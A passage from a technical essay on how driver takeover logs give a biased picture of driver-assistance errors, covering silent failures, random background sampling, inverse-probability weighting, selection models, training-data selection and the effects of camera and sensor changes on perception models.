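A carmaker faces the same difficulty when it compares software versions. If takeovers fall from 1,000 a month to 600 after an update, the model may have improved, or owners may have disliked the update and used the assistance 40% less. To tell which, the company needs the distance driven with the assistance on, broken down by software version, sensor suite, road type, light and weather. The car can add up these distances itself and send only the totals, so the company should have them.

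With such a record, researchers can calculate rates. One study of Tesla drivers around Boston, also cited by Perez and colleagues, found one "tricky situation" for every 9.2 miles of Autopilot driving, defined as a situation that could have led to damage or injury if the driver had not dealt with it. But dividing the number of takeovers by the distance driven gives only a takeover rate, not an error rate, because it leaves out the silent failures.

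### Errors that driver and model share

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would produce a biased log. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues trained programs to play simple video games, then moved them to versions with a hidden difference. In one game, the program had learned to stand under falling fruit. The new version included bad fruit that the program should have avoided, but it could not tell which fruit was bad. The researchers counted a situation as a blind spot if the program's usual move would be wrong in at least one of the real situations that looked the same to it.

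The researchers then trained a second model to predict the blind spots from the judgements of a simulated supervisor who could see the difference. They evaluated it by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score on new situations was 0.994 when the supervisor judged the program's moves in randomly chosen situations, but 0.461 when the supervisor watched the program play and corrected its mistakes.

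This supervisor never missed a wrong move, so inattention can't explain the drop. The method treats the absence of a correction as approval, which is safe with this supervisor but not with customers. The corrections affected which situations the program reached. A strict supervisor steps in at the first departure from the best move, so the program rarely reaches the situations where it would have made other mistakes. Similarly, when a driver takes over 120 metres from the van, the log doesn't show whether the system would have braked at 110. The games are far simpler than driving, and the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect in cars, but the mechanism should apply to both.

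A later paper, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), assumes that the human has blind spots too. In its driving illustration, the program handles lorries well but does not account for what is special about ambulances, while the human recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable among large lorries. The method looks for situations where the two would act differently. If the human seems to be responding to something the program does not account for, such as an ambulance, the method marks a blind spot of the program. It finds the human's blind spots in the simulator, where the program can calculate that the human's likely action would turn out badly. Control then goes to whichever of the two is safer.

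This method works only if the human or the program uses every feature that matters, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume. If both ignore one of these features, they act alike and the method detects no error. Takeover logs have the same limitation when the camera network and the driver both miss an object on the road.

Models and drivers are likely to make some of the same errors because cameras and eyes both work less well in poor light. Suppose a model meets 1,000 stopped vehicles at dusk, half with reflective markings and half dark. It misses 2% of the marked vehicles and 40% of the dark ones, and drivers overlook the same proportions. The model then misses 210 vehicles, and drivers fail to correct about 80 of these errors, nearly all involving dark vehicles. An analyst who knew only the average miss rate, 21% for both model and driver, and assumed their errors were independent would expect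 44 uncorrected errors, just over half the actual number.

A supervisor with different weaknesses can find some of these cases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the supervisor could be another machine with complementary sensors. A lidar provides its own light, so it may detect a dark vehicle that both the camera and the driver missed, although it will have its own weaknesses.

### When the model improves

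Retraining on takeovers changes the next log. Suppose the carmaker in the 19-to-1 example retrains its model on its 400 clips, which removes 90% of the unneeded braking, but the model still misses as many objects as before and drivers are no more or less attentive.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in engaged driving | 2,000 | 1,100 | −45% |
| Errors corrected by drivers | 1,000 | 145 | −85.5% |
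| Clips in the log | 400 | 58 | −85.5% |
| Errors nobody corrected | 1,000 | 955 | −4.5% |

Retraining hardly changed the number of uncorrected errors, although the new model is about seven times better when measured by takeovers. It mostly removed errors that drivers notice, so drivers now correct 13% of the model's errors instead of 50%.

Drivers may also become less attentive as they see fewer mistakes. Suppose another model makes 1,000 errors, and drivers correct half. An update removes 200 of the errors, but drivers relax and correct only 30% of the remaining 800. The company would see takeovers fall from 500 to 240, even though uncorrected errors had risen from 500 to 560.

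Some evidence supports this second effect. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, drivers reported feeling more comfortable about not monitoring the automation closely as they gained experience, and the cars of more experienced participants issued more warnings. The AAA Foundation cautions that some of the change may reflect people getting used to multitasking in a particular car, whatever its automation. Growing experience also differs from an improving model. A better model seems likely to speed up the loss of attention, but the size of the effect is unknown.

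A carmaker can look for this effect in its own data. Once labellers have worked out when a hazard first became visible, they can measure how long the driver took to react. If drivers take longer to react to similar hazards from one software version to the next, they are probably paying less attention. The measurement will understate the change because it leaves out drivers who never reacted.

### Fixing the noticed errors first

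A carmaker could reasonably reply that frequent errors with plenty of recordings are a sensible place to start. Drivers also tend to notice the errors that matter. They don't take over when the car fails to detect a litter bin on the verge, for example, because they don't need to.

The game experiments give this reply some support. In the second game, a program had to fly a bird between pipes and could ask for help when it predicted a blind spot. A program that never asked scored −319, and one that always asked scored about 13. A program that had learned its blind spots from a strict supervisor's corrections scored −147 while asking only 21% of the time. Training on the biased sample therefore produced about half the improvement that came from always asking.

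Whether the noticed errors should come first depends on how much harm each kind does. By the time a driver overrides an unneeded brake, the car behind may already have had to react, so all 1,000 unneeded brakes carry some risk. The risk from missed objects comes mainly from the 950 that drivers did not correct. If an unneeded brake and a missed object are equally dangerous, the two problems are about the same size, not 19 to 1 as in the log. If a missed object is ten times as dangerous, missed objects should come first, even though they make up only 5% of the log. If nearly all the missed objects are litter bins, the order suggested by the log is right.

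Crash data suggest that unnoticed errors can be very harmful. In NHTSA's review, 13 of the 211 crashes into something in the car's path were fatal. None of the 145 crashes after a loss of grip or the 111 after an apparently accidental steering override were fatal. NHTSA explains that crashes into obstacles are often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately, so the car hits at high speed.

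Training on logged takeovers can reduce one error while making another worse. Unneeded braking and missed objects often depend on the same threshold, the probability the network must assign to a dark shape before the car treats it as an obstacle. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the shapes in the two sets of errors. On the road, half of these shapes are real objects, but in the log only 20 out of 400 are. A network trained on those clips, even with perfect labels, would learn to give such a shape a 5% chance of being real instead of 50%, and the car would brake for fewer real objects. Other training data would weaken the effect but might not remove it. Drivers would complain less about unneeded braking, and few of the additional missed objects would appear in the log.

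Starting with noticed errors therefore makes sense when engineers can fix them separately, as with a wrong speed limit in the map. For unneeded braking, the team should also measure how many objects the new model misses, using recordings made whether or not the driver took over.

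## Correcting the sample

A carmaker can get recordings that don't depend on takeovers by having its cars save clips of engaged driving at random. This background sample can reveal silent failures of unknown kinds, because nobody has to suspect an error before the car saves the clip. It can also show how common those failures are, because every moment of engaged driving has a known chance of being saved. Other remedies reweight or select clips the company already has, compare the model with another model or with better sensors, or look for failures where someone expects them.

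### Sampling at random

Suppose a company collects 5,000 random 20-second clips, and reviewers find that the model missed an object in 10 of them. The estimated rate is 0.2% of clips, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.37%. The interval is wide despite the 5,000 clips because its width depends mainly on the number of failures, and reviewers found only ten.

The company can now estimate an inclusion probability, which it could not do from the log alone. If the fleet drives a million hours a month with the assistance on, it drives 180 million 20-second stretches. The model should miss an object in about 360,000 of them, or between 170,000 and 660,000 given the interval. If the log contains 7,200 clips of missed objects from that month, the inclusion probability for such stretches is about 2%, and plausibly between 1% and 4%.

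Rare failures are much harder to find this way. Suppose the model misses an unlit van once in every 10,000 hours. The 5,000 clips cover only 28 hours, so the chance that they include such a miss is about 0.3%. The company would need 1.8 million clips to expect one example. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that failures are rare. If n clips contain none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per clip. Here that limit is 0.06%, which would still allow 108,000 failures a month in this fleet.

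The draw also has to be random in practice. The car should pick moments at random from all driving with the system engaged, keep each clip until it can send it, and report any clip it loses. Researchers often have good reasons not to choose comparison clips at random. Wang and Zhou, for example, chose uneventful episodes with starting speeds similar to those of their takeovers, which makes the two groups easier to compare.

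### Reviewing the clips

Reviewing 5,000 clips is feasible. For DriveDNA, the dataset of human driving, Wang and colleagues had five annotators watch 1,000 random events in each of five classes. The annotators also checked all 36,488 lane-change candidates with usable video, and halved that work by merging candidates that overlapped in time. But they only had to confirm a manoeuvre that a rule had already found, and searching a video for an object that isn't on the model's list takes longer. At two minutes a clip, 5,000 clips would take about 170 hours.

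Reviewers will overlook some failures, partly because failures are rare. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched road videos lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other. When participants received feedback after every clip, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often in the 4% session. Warning participants about the effect beforehand made no difference.

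The effect was much smaller without feedback, and a reviewer can replay a clip, so these figures probably overstate the problem for each viewing. But failures in the example are 20 times rarer than hazards were in the 4% session. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

A company can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting clips with known failures in the queue. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted failures, they probably found about 80% of the real ones, and the estimate rises from 10 failures to 12.5. This assumes the planted failures are as hard to spot as the real ones, but they may well be easier, since someone has already spotted them.

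An offline model with access to the whole clip can help estimate how many failures the reviewers missed. Suppose the reviewers find eight failures and the model finds seven, with five in common. If their misses are independent, the reviewers found about 5/7 of all failures, as they did of the model's seven, so the total is about 8 ÷ (5/7) = 11.2. Together they found ten, so both missed about one. Their misses are probably not independent, because a dark object is hard for both to detect, so the true total is likely to be higher. The estimate also leaves out objects that left no trace in the recording, which neither can find.

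### Weighting clips by their inclusion probability

With estimates of the inclusion probabilities, the company can correct the takeover log. Inverse-probability weighting weights each clip by 1/π, where π is the clip's inclusion probability. In the earlier example, the log held 380 clips of unneeded braking and 20 of missed objects, with inclusion probabilities of 0.38 and 0.02. Each braking clip gets a weight of 1/0.38 ≈ 2.63, and each missed-object clip gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The weighted total for each type is 1,000, which restores the true proportions.

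The second total is unstable because it is based on only 20 clips. If the log had happened to contain 15 or 25, the estimate would have been 750 or 1,250. In 95% of such logs, chance variation would leave the estimate for missed objects between about 570 and 1,430, compared with 920 to 1,080 for braking. For an average over all the errors, applying the formula for the effective number of drivers to the weights gives an effective sample of 76 clips instead of 400.

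Those ranges assume that the company knows the inclusion probabilities exactly. If it knows only that the probability for missed objects is between 1% and 4%, the same 20 clips could represent from 500 to 2,000 errors. Engineers often limit the largest weights to make an estimate steadier. A limit of 20 would do that here, but the estimate of missed objects would be only 400.

Weighting can't correct for events whose inclusion probability is zero. Suppose the model also misses 1,000 pieces of dark debris that drivers never notice. The log has no clips of them, so the weighted total stays at 2,000 errors when the true total is 3,000. In general, an event with inclusion probability π adds π × 1/π = 1 to the expected total if π is above zero, and nothing if π is zero.

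*What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes software that searches aerial footage in steps to save bandwidth. On one flight with four staged events, the software reported one. A black pickup on the verge got through detection and tracking but never passed the next test, the structural gate, and would not have passed a wider version of it either. Better analysis in the later steps could not have recovered the pickup. The paper calls the result thin, but a car that decides in steps what to save can lose events in the same way.

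### The TriDrive sampling design

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an unusually complete example of weighted sampling in *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*. Their system, TriDrive, forecasts what the driver, car and road will do over the next few seconds and warns the driver when necessary. They wanted to compare three warning systems on 53.6 hours of recorded driving, about half of it with the assistance on. Labelling all of it would have taken too long, so they divided the time into groups, or strata, and sampled each one separately.

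One stratum covered moments when at least one system raised an alert. It supplied 159 usable clips, with extra draws where the systems disagreed and a cap on the number from each driver. Another stratum, silent background, supplied 40 clips from moments when the car was moving and more than 12.5 seconds from any alert. The team also labelled 100 clips chosen without reference to the systems, but left them out of the frequency estimates.

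Some drivers received no draws and so had an inclusion probability of zero. The paper states this openly and gives the coverage, which is the share of each group's events that came from drivers with some chance of selection. It was 81% for the alert stratum overall, and between 58% and 94% for its subgroups. To make up for the missing drivers, the weight has an extra factor:

w = (N_all / N_covered) / π.

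For example, all three systems raised alerts in 71 events while the assistance was on. Of these, 42 came from drivers who had some chance of selection, and the team labelled six of the 42. If the 42 were equally likely to be drawn, each labelled clip had π = 6/42 and a weight of (71/42) × 7, or about 12. Each clip then represents seven events from drivers who had some chance of selection and about five from drivers who had none. The weight is right only if the drivers who had no chance of selection resemble the rest.

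The weighted results were unstable because a few clips carried nearly all the weight. Reviewers found 33 events in the weighted clips of assisted driving, but five from the silent background carried 99.7% of the weight, and one of those carried 42.5%. One version of TriDrive seemed to catch 44% of events when set to raise ten alerts an hour, with a 95% interval from 0% to 99%, but only 0.2% when set to raise twenty. The drop may be due to the 60-second pause after each alert, which can suppress a later alert that would have counted.

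The sample needed more clips from the silent background, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A standard rule for estimating a total is to sample each stratum in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of moments in the stratum and p is the share that contain an event. Suppose a recording has 1,000 alert moments, 30% with an event, and 100,000 silent moments, 0.5% with an event. Under this rule, 94% of the clips would come from the silent stratum, whereas TriDrive took 20% from it. A team looking for failures to train on would instead sample mostly alert moments, because in this example they are 60 times as likely to contain an event.

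The team also planned to use two independent reviewers but replaced them with a five-member committee that agreed on one label per clip. As a result, nobody can tell how often individual reviewers would have disagreed. The weights also multiply the effect of any labelling mistake.

### Modelling the selection

Weighting fails if the chance of being logged depends on something nobody recorded. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed a model for such cases. In a standard example, researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people who would earn little may be less likely to take one.

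For a takeover log, the outcome y might be how late the model detected an object. It depends on recorded conditions x, so that y = xβ + ε. The event enters the log only if zγ + u is above zero, where z contains recorded influences on being logged, and ε and u represent everything unrecorded. If ε and u are jointly normal, u has a variance of 1, ε has a standard deviation of σ, and their correlation is ρ, then the average outcome among logged events is

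E(y | x, z, logged) = xβ + ρσ · φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The last term is the selection bias. An analyst first estimates γ from logged and unlogged events together, then includes the ratio φ/Φ as an extra variable when estimating β.

The first step is already difficult because it requires the conditions z for events that did not enter the log. A takeover log has no rows for silent failures, whereas a wage survey includes people without jobs. A background sample can supply some of the missing failures, but it contained only ten in the earlier example.

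The method also works much better with a variable that affects whether an event is logged but not how badly the model errs. Darkness is unsuitable because it affects both. A company could create such a variable by giving a random half of its cars stricter attention warnings, as long as the warnings don't change where and when drivers use the assistance. Even then, the result for errors that drivers almost never notice would depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution.

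### Choosing clips for training

Weighting works better for measurement than for training. If 20 clips each count 50 times, a large network can memorise them. The true proportions may also be the wrong target for training, since a model learns little from another hour of empty motorway, while failing to detect a van can kill someone. It can therefore make sense to oversample rare failures in proportion to the harm they do.

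Oversampling distorts the probabilities the network learns, but engineers can often correct this afterwards. Suppose half of the dark shapes in the training set are real objects, compared with one in 20 on the road. The odds of a real object are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 19 on the road, so engineers divide the network's odds by 19. An output of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes about 17%. The correction works only if the real objects in the training set look like those on the road. The figure of one in 20 should come from a background sample.

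Another approach is to choose clips by how much they improve the model. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, call their method MOSAIC. It divides a pool of clips into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips in each group by the current model's driving score on them. Small pilot runs then estimate the improvement from adding n clips from group i:

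ΔU_i(n) = a_i(1 − exp(−n/τ_i)).

Here a_i is the most that the group can add, and τ_i describes how quickly its clips stop helping. MOSAIC adds one clip at a time from the group with the largest expected gain. In one experiment, it first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, then mostly from Pittsburgh, and chose clips from Las Vegas only when those from the other cities could add little more.

A model trained on 2,400 clips chosen by MOSAIC performed as well as one trained on the whole pool of 4,141, with 42% fewer clips. In a larger pool, 4,000 clips chosen by MOSAIC gave a driving score of 84.3, compared with 80.4 for a random choice and 73.5 for the clips on which the model was least certain. Selecting clips by the model's own uncertainty did worse than random selection here, so uncertainty may be a poor guide to a model's blind spots.

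Other selection methods can overlook the same things the model does. In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to full-data performance with 30% of a public dataset. Their method selects clips in which the model's representation of road users and the map changes most, then keeps the frames in which the model confidently detects something nearby. If the model misses the unlit van, the van does not count towards either step. MOSAIC would be more likely to choose the clip, because its driving score can penalise a collision with a labelled van even if the model missed it.

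Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, began by sorting clips into 240 categories by the car's speed changes, its turning and the kinds of road user nearby, and taking clips from the categories that their training set covered thinly. A roadworks detour and a school bus unloading could fall into the same category, so they also tagged the scenes with a vision-language model. In later rounds, they searched for clips similar to the model's failures. They chose 1,400 clips in all from a pool of 9,924.

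All three methods choose from clips that a company already has. If those clips come from takeovers, the methods can use them more efficiently but cannot find a failure that none of them shows.

### Finding failures that the log lacks

To find new failures, a company has to record more driving or compare its model with something else. These remedies can find different failures.

| Remedy | What it can find | What it misses |
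|---|---|---|
| Background sample | Any fairly common error, including unknown kinds | Rare errors, and objects that reviewers can't see in the recording |
| Shadow-mode disagreement | Errors on which two models differ, even if the driver did nothing | Errors that both models make |
| Reference cars | Objects that the customer's sensors or model missed | Errors on roads and in weather where these cars don't drive |
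| Targeted collection | More examples of a suspected weakness | Weaknesses that nobody suspects |
| Data selection | The most useful clips in an existing pool | Anything absent from the pool |

A reference car carries the same sensors as a customer's car along with better ones, such as a high-resolution lidar. Engineers run the customer car's model on data from the ordinary sensors and compare its output with what the better sensors recorded. This can reveal objects that the ordinary camera shows only as darkness and that no reviewer of a background clip would find. Reference cars are expensive, so there are few of them, and employees usually drive them on planned routes.

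Once a company suspects a weakness, the natural next step is to collect data that targets it. The company could request clips of stationary vehicles at dusk from its fleet, or park an unlit van on a test track. Synthetic scenes can add variety, but Reis and colleagues rate simulation and generative AI as poor at covering rare events, and both depend on real recordings as a reference.

Combining these methods makes sense. Shadow mode and reference cars can suggest where the model fails, targeted collection can supply training examples, and a background sample can estimate how common the failures are. The company should record the source of each clip before pooling them, because otherwise it would lose the inclusion probabilities.

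### Testing whether the correction worked

Drivers used for testing should not appear in the training data, because the model may recognise them. The TriDrive project split its 162 drivers into 96 for training, 17 for tuning and 49 for testing. In assisted driving, a simple classifier could identify the driver from the model's internal representation 73% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common driver.

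Wang and colleagues also tested on 60 new drivers, in cars absent from the original data. On a scale from 0 to 1, connecting the driver and road information to the vehicle forecast improved predictions of steering in assisted driving by 0.075 for the new drivers, nearly as much as the 0.084 for the original test drivers. The score itself fell from 0.46 to 0.32, although this measure also tends to fall when the events it predicts are rarer.

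A company also needs a random test set, separate from its takeover test. Ren and colleagues raised their model's success rate by about 11 percentage points, but only on scenes from takeover logs. Suppose such scenes make up one in 1,000 clips of engaged driving. An 11-point gain then prevents failures in about 0.011% of all clips. If the new model also fails in an extra 0.05% of ordinary clips, it causes more than four times as many failures as it prevents, and the takeover test will not detect the new failures.

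The company would need about 140,000 random clips for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.25%. It could review fewer clips by running both models on the same ones and checking only those where their outputs differ. This misses failures that the models share, but those don't affect the difference between their failure rates. The method works better for finding missed objects than for judging driving decisions, because a recording can't show how traffic would have reacted to a different plan.

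The report should give results separately for each class of failure, with the number of cases and a confidence interval, because in a combined total a large fall in unneeded braking can hide a rise in missed objects. Separate results can also be used to test the weights. Suppose the weighted log implies that the two errors are equally common, but a new background sample that wasn't used to set the weights contains 12 cases of unneeded braking and 35 missed objects. The company has probably overestimated how often missed objects enter the log, and so made their weights too small. If the sample contains no failures in a class, the report should give an upper limit of 3/n, where n is the sample size, rather than a rate of zero.

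## Working out what a sensor change alters

A weighted log or a random sample describes the cars that recorded it. If the next version of the car has different cameras or an added lidar, engineers have to work out how much of the old log still applies. That depends on the change, because a new lens, a relocated camera and a missing radar affect the recordings differently.

### Kinds of sensor change

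| Change | What the network receives | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor removed | Nothing where it used to receive radar or lidar data | It relied on that sensor for distance or speed |
| Sensor added | Data of a kind that no old recording contains | It can't learn to use the new sensor from old takeovers |
| Cameras moved | The same road from a different height, angle or position | It misjudges distances |
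| Resolution or field of view changed | Objects that cover more or fewer pixels | It misjudges distances, or misses small objects |
| Colour filter or image processing changed | Different colours, contrast and noise from the same scene | Faint objects look unfamiliar or disappear |

Most upgrades combine several of these changes. Replacing a lidar or radar is also a change, even if the new unit is in the same position. *Deep Transfer Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of laser beams and the radar's resolution and noise among the ways training data can differ from the data a car encounters in use.

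The change in the last row is easy to overlook because it doesn't require new hardware. A software update can change the image processing in every car overnight, so the carmaker should also save the image-processing software's version with each clip.

Mixing recordings made before and after a sensor was added can teach a model a misleading cue. Suppose most of the takeover clips come from older cars without a lidar, while the clips of ordinary driving come from new cars that have one. A network trained to recognise risky moments could learn to treat missing lidar data as a sign of danger. This is the same kind of shortcut as recognising a file format, and it would fail once every car had a lidar.

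### How many pixels an object covers

If a camera's image is W pixels wide and covers F degrees, an object of width w at distance d covers about

n = (W/F) · 2 arctan(w/2d)

pixels, with the angle in degrees. A person 0.5 metres wide at 100 metres spans about 0.29 degrees. With 1,280 pixels across 50 degrees, the person is about 7 pixels wide. With 2,896 pixels across the same 50 degrees, the person is about 17 pixels wide. (The formula spreads the pixels evenly over the view, which real lenses don't quite do.)

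How far away a camera can pick out a person depends on its lens as well as its number of pixels. If the carmaker fits the 2,896-pixel camera with a 120-degree lens, the person is 7 pixels wide again. The new camera covers more of the pavement, but it can't pick out a person any further away than the old one could.

Even with the narrow lens, a network trained on the old camera may not use the extra detail, or may not receive it at all, because developers often shrink images to save computation. In *CoIn3D*, for example, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) shrank images to 704 pixels across for one of their detectors. At that width and with a 50-degree view, the person covers about 4 pixels whichever camera took the picture.

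Feeding the network the full image creates a different problem. The person at 100 metres appears as large as a person at 44 metres did in the old camera's images, so a network that estimates distance from size will place the person much too close. Someone at 226 metres is about 7 pixels wide in the new image. The network may well recognise the shape, but it learned from the old camera that people of this size are 100 metres away. The old clips probably contain no labels for people at 226 metres, who were only about 3 pixels wide, so the network needs new labels as well as new images to use the extra range.

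Kuang and colleagues measured how much such differences can reduce accuracy. They trained a detector called BEVDepth on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested it on another, Waymo, which has a very different camera layout. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The detector scored 0.040 on cars in the Waymo data, compared with 0.552 for one trained on Waymo.

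Magnification seems to explain much of the loss, although the two datasets also differ in their roads and traffic. Multiplying the focal length, which sets the magnification, by k makes the same object cover k² times as many pixels. Training on artificial views from varied cameras barely helped by itself, with a score of 0.041. The score rose to 0.332 when the researchers also divided the network's internal signals by the square of the focal length, a correction that could hardly have made up for differences in roads or traffic.

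### Moving a camera

A camera also gives a network clues about distance through its height. On a flat road, a camera at height H sees a point on the road at an angle θ below the horizon, and the distance to that point is

d = H / tan θ.

A network trained on one car can learn this relation without anyone programming it. Suppose the old car's camera is 1.3 metres above the road, and the carmaker fits the same camera to a taller car, at 1.6 metres. From the taller car, the wheels of an unlit van 150 metres ahead appear as far below the horizon as the wheels of a van 122 metres ahead did from the old car. A network that still relies on the old height would underestimate the van's distance by 28 metres.

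Small changes in camera angle can also reduce accuracy. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation* (2023), tilting the cameras by 10 degrees reduced the overlap between a network's overhead map and the true one by 17%. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that changing only the cameras' position and orientation reduced mAP by up to 67%.

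### A benchmark that changes only the cameras

Comparing real datasets cannot isolate the effect of the cameras, because the roads, weather and labelling rules also differ. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the same drives with 14 camera layouts, or rigs. The researchers, from Porsche and two German universities, ran each scene once in the CARLA simulator, recorded the path of every road user, and replayed the recording for each rig with the same weather. The benchmark has 724,500 images from 115 scenes, each 30 seconds long and sampled at two frames a second. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) had earlier used the same idea with one small car and one SUV.

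The base rig has eight cameras on an SUV, each with a 65-degree view. Five variants each differ from it in one way. One rotates the cameras, one moves them, one widens their view to 90 degrees, and the other two have six and ten cameras. The remaining eight rigs are more varied and include a sports car with four 120-degree cameras, a fire engine and a heavy lorry.

Bader and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. They measured the loss from rig A to rig B as

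loss = [mAP(A→A) − mAP(A→B)] / mAP(A→A),

where the first letter is the training rig and the second is the test rig. When the field of view changed to one unlike those in training, three of the four detectors (BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR) suffered what the paper calls a "near total collapse".

This is expected from the geometry. Every image is 1,280 pixels wide, so widening the view from 65 to 90 degrees shrinks an object straight ahead by a factor of about 1.57. A car 30 metres away then appears the same size as one 47 metres away did in the narrower view. A detector can therefore recognise the car but misjudge its distance.

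Training BEVFusion on a mixture of rigs improved its average result on unfamiliar rigs, but did not beat the best results from training on a single rig. The team used data from six rigs, keeping the total amount the same as for a single rig, and tested the model on three others. Its accuracy was 38%, 71% and 48% lower than that of models trained on those three rigs. A carmaker with a varied fleet should therefore still expect to need recordings from the new car.

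The percentages are less certain than they look because the detectors were weak even on the rigs they were trained on, where the best averaged an mAP of only 0.163. The simulated car averaged 16 km/h and the labels stopped at 80 metres, so the benchmark can't test whether a car would detect the van at 150 metres on a motorway. It also leaves out differences in colour, noise and lens distortion, so it doesn't measure the full effect of replacing a camera.

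### Measuring the distance between rigs

Bader and colleagues also wanted to predict from the camera specifications which rigs would be hardest to transfer between. They defined two measures. Rig Variance describes how much the cameras on one car differ from each other. It is the average, over all pairs of cameras on the car, of

D = λ_t Δt + λ_r Δr + λ_f Δf,

where Δt, Δr and Δf are the differences in position, orientation and field of view, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the λs are weights. Models generally did worse when tested on rigs with a high variance. Training on some of these rigs, however, made BEVDet and BEVFusion better at handling unfamiliar ones.

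Rig Contrastive Distance compares two cars. It gives each pair of cameras, one from each car, a cost:

C = λ_t · (distance between them) + λ_r · (angle between them) + λ_f · (difference in field of view).

It then matches the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible, and combines the average cost of the matched pairs, C̄, with a penalty for a different number of cameras:

RigCD = α C̄ + (1 − α) · |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B).

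For a car with eight cameras and one with six, the penalty is 2/8, or 0.25, before weighting.

The team set the weights using the base rig and its variants, then tested the measure on the other rigs. For three detectors, the measure ranked the losses fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.72, 0.73 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the fourth, Fast-BEV, the correlation was 0.10, but it rose to 0.59 when the team set the weights using all four detectors together.

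Bader and colleagues conclude that camera position matters most because it received the largest weight. But the weights multiply quantities in different units, so they can't be compared directly. If the field of view is measured in degrees, widening it from 65 to 90 adds about 5.7 to the cost for BEVDet, while moving a camera by half a metre adds about 1.2.

The researchers' own test of dropping one term at a time also suggests that field of view matters most for BEVDet and BEVFusion. Without that term, the correlation fell to 0.33 for both, while dropping the position term hardly changed it. For PETR, position did matter most, and dropping it reduced the correlation from 0.80 to 0.22. A company using the measure should therefore set the weights with its own model. It could then rank its older cars by how closely their cameras match the new car's, and start with the logs from the closest.

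### Colour filters and image processing

Each pixel in a camera usually records light through a filter of one colour. Software fills in the missing colours (demosaicking), then adjusts brightness and contrast, reduces noise and compresses the image. A carmaker can change any of these steps without moving the camera.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, tested several camera properties by simulating cameras in detail and training a network to find cars. Pixel size affected how well the network transferred from one camera to another. Demosaicking mattered a lot with 8-bit images, which have 256 levels of brightness, but not with 10-bit images, which have 1,024. The network also performed well on raw 10-bit sensor data, without demosaicking. The team left out its results for pedestrians because the simulated people were not realistic enough.

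A test with real cameras also found a mild effect. *UniISP* (2026) trained an image processor on low-light pictures from a Sony camera and tested it on pictures from a Nikon. It reached an mAP of 32.1 out of 100, 2.1 points below the baseline for unprocessed images. Both cameras are high-quality consumer models, so the gap between two generations of car camera might be larger.

Image processing probably matters most in the dark. *POS-ISP* (2026) applied processing settings chosen for normally lit pictures to dark ones. The resulting images were underexposed or locally flat, and detection got worse. An engineer who tunes a new camera so that its images look good by day could therefore make an unlit van at dusk harder to detect than it was with the old camera.

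### Sensor differences and road differences

When a model does badly in a new car, the cause may be the new sensors or the new places where people drive the car. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider the sensors the larger cause in their own test. They rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in the CARLA simulator and gave the simulated car a sensor layout similar to the one used for nuScenes. A detector trained on these simulated drives scored 0.632 for vehicles in the simulator but 0.129 on real nuScenes images. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on the real images.

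Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to both the sensor data and the surroundings, with the sensor data "being dominant". They point to image processing, compression, resolution, frame rate, field of view and lens distortion. Their explanation is plausible, especially as the layouts were similar, but they did not measure the two effects separately. They also compared simulation with reality, and a simulated car's paint, reflections and shadows differ from a real car's regardless of the camera.

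A test on real images in the simulation study by Liu and colleagues gives some support to the claim. They trained on either city or motorway scenes from one large dataset and tested on both. On each kind of road, training on the other kind lowered the score by only about two points out of 100 compared with training on the same kind. However, the dataset's images came from many cameras, which may have made the network more adaptable. A carmaker could isolate the effect of a sensor change by putting both sensor suites on one car and recording with them at the same time.

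### Three mismatches in an old log

Old recordings can differ from what the new car needs in their inputs, their labels and the events they include. Engineers should check each separately, because fixing one does not fix the others.

A sensor change most obviously affects the model's inputs. The old images have the wrong resolution, viewpoint or colours, and the old clips lack data from any new sensor. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across different kinds of data, notes that most methods for aligning features or transferring image style address this sort of difference. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found in *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* that combining datasets from different sensor setups without correcting for the differences caused drastic drops in accuracy.

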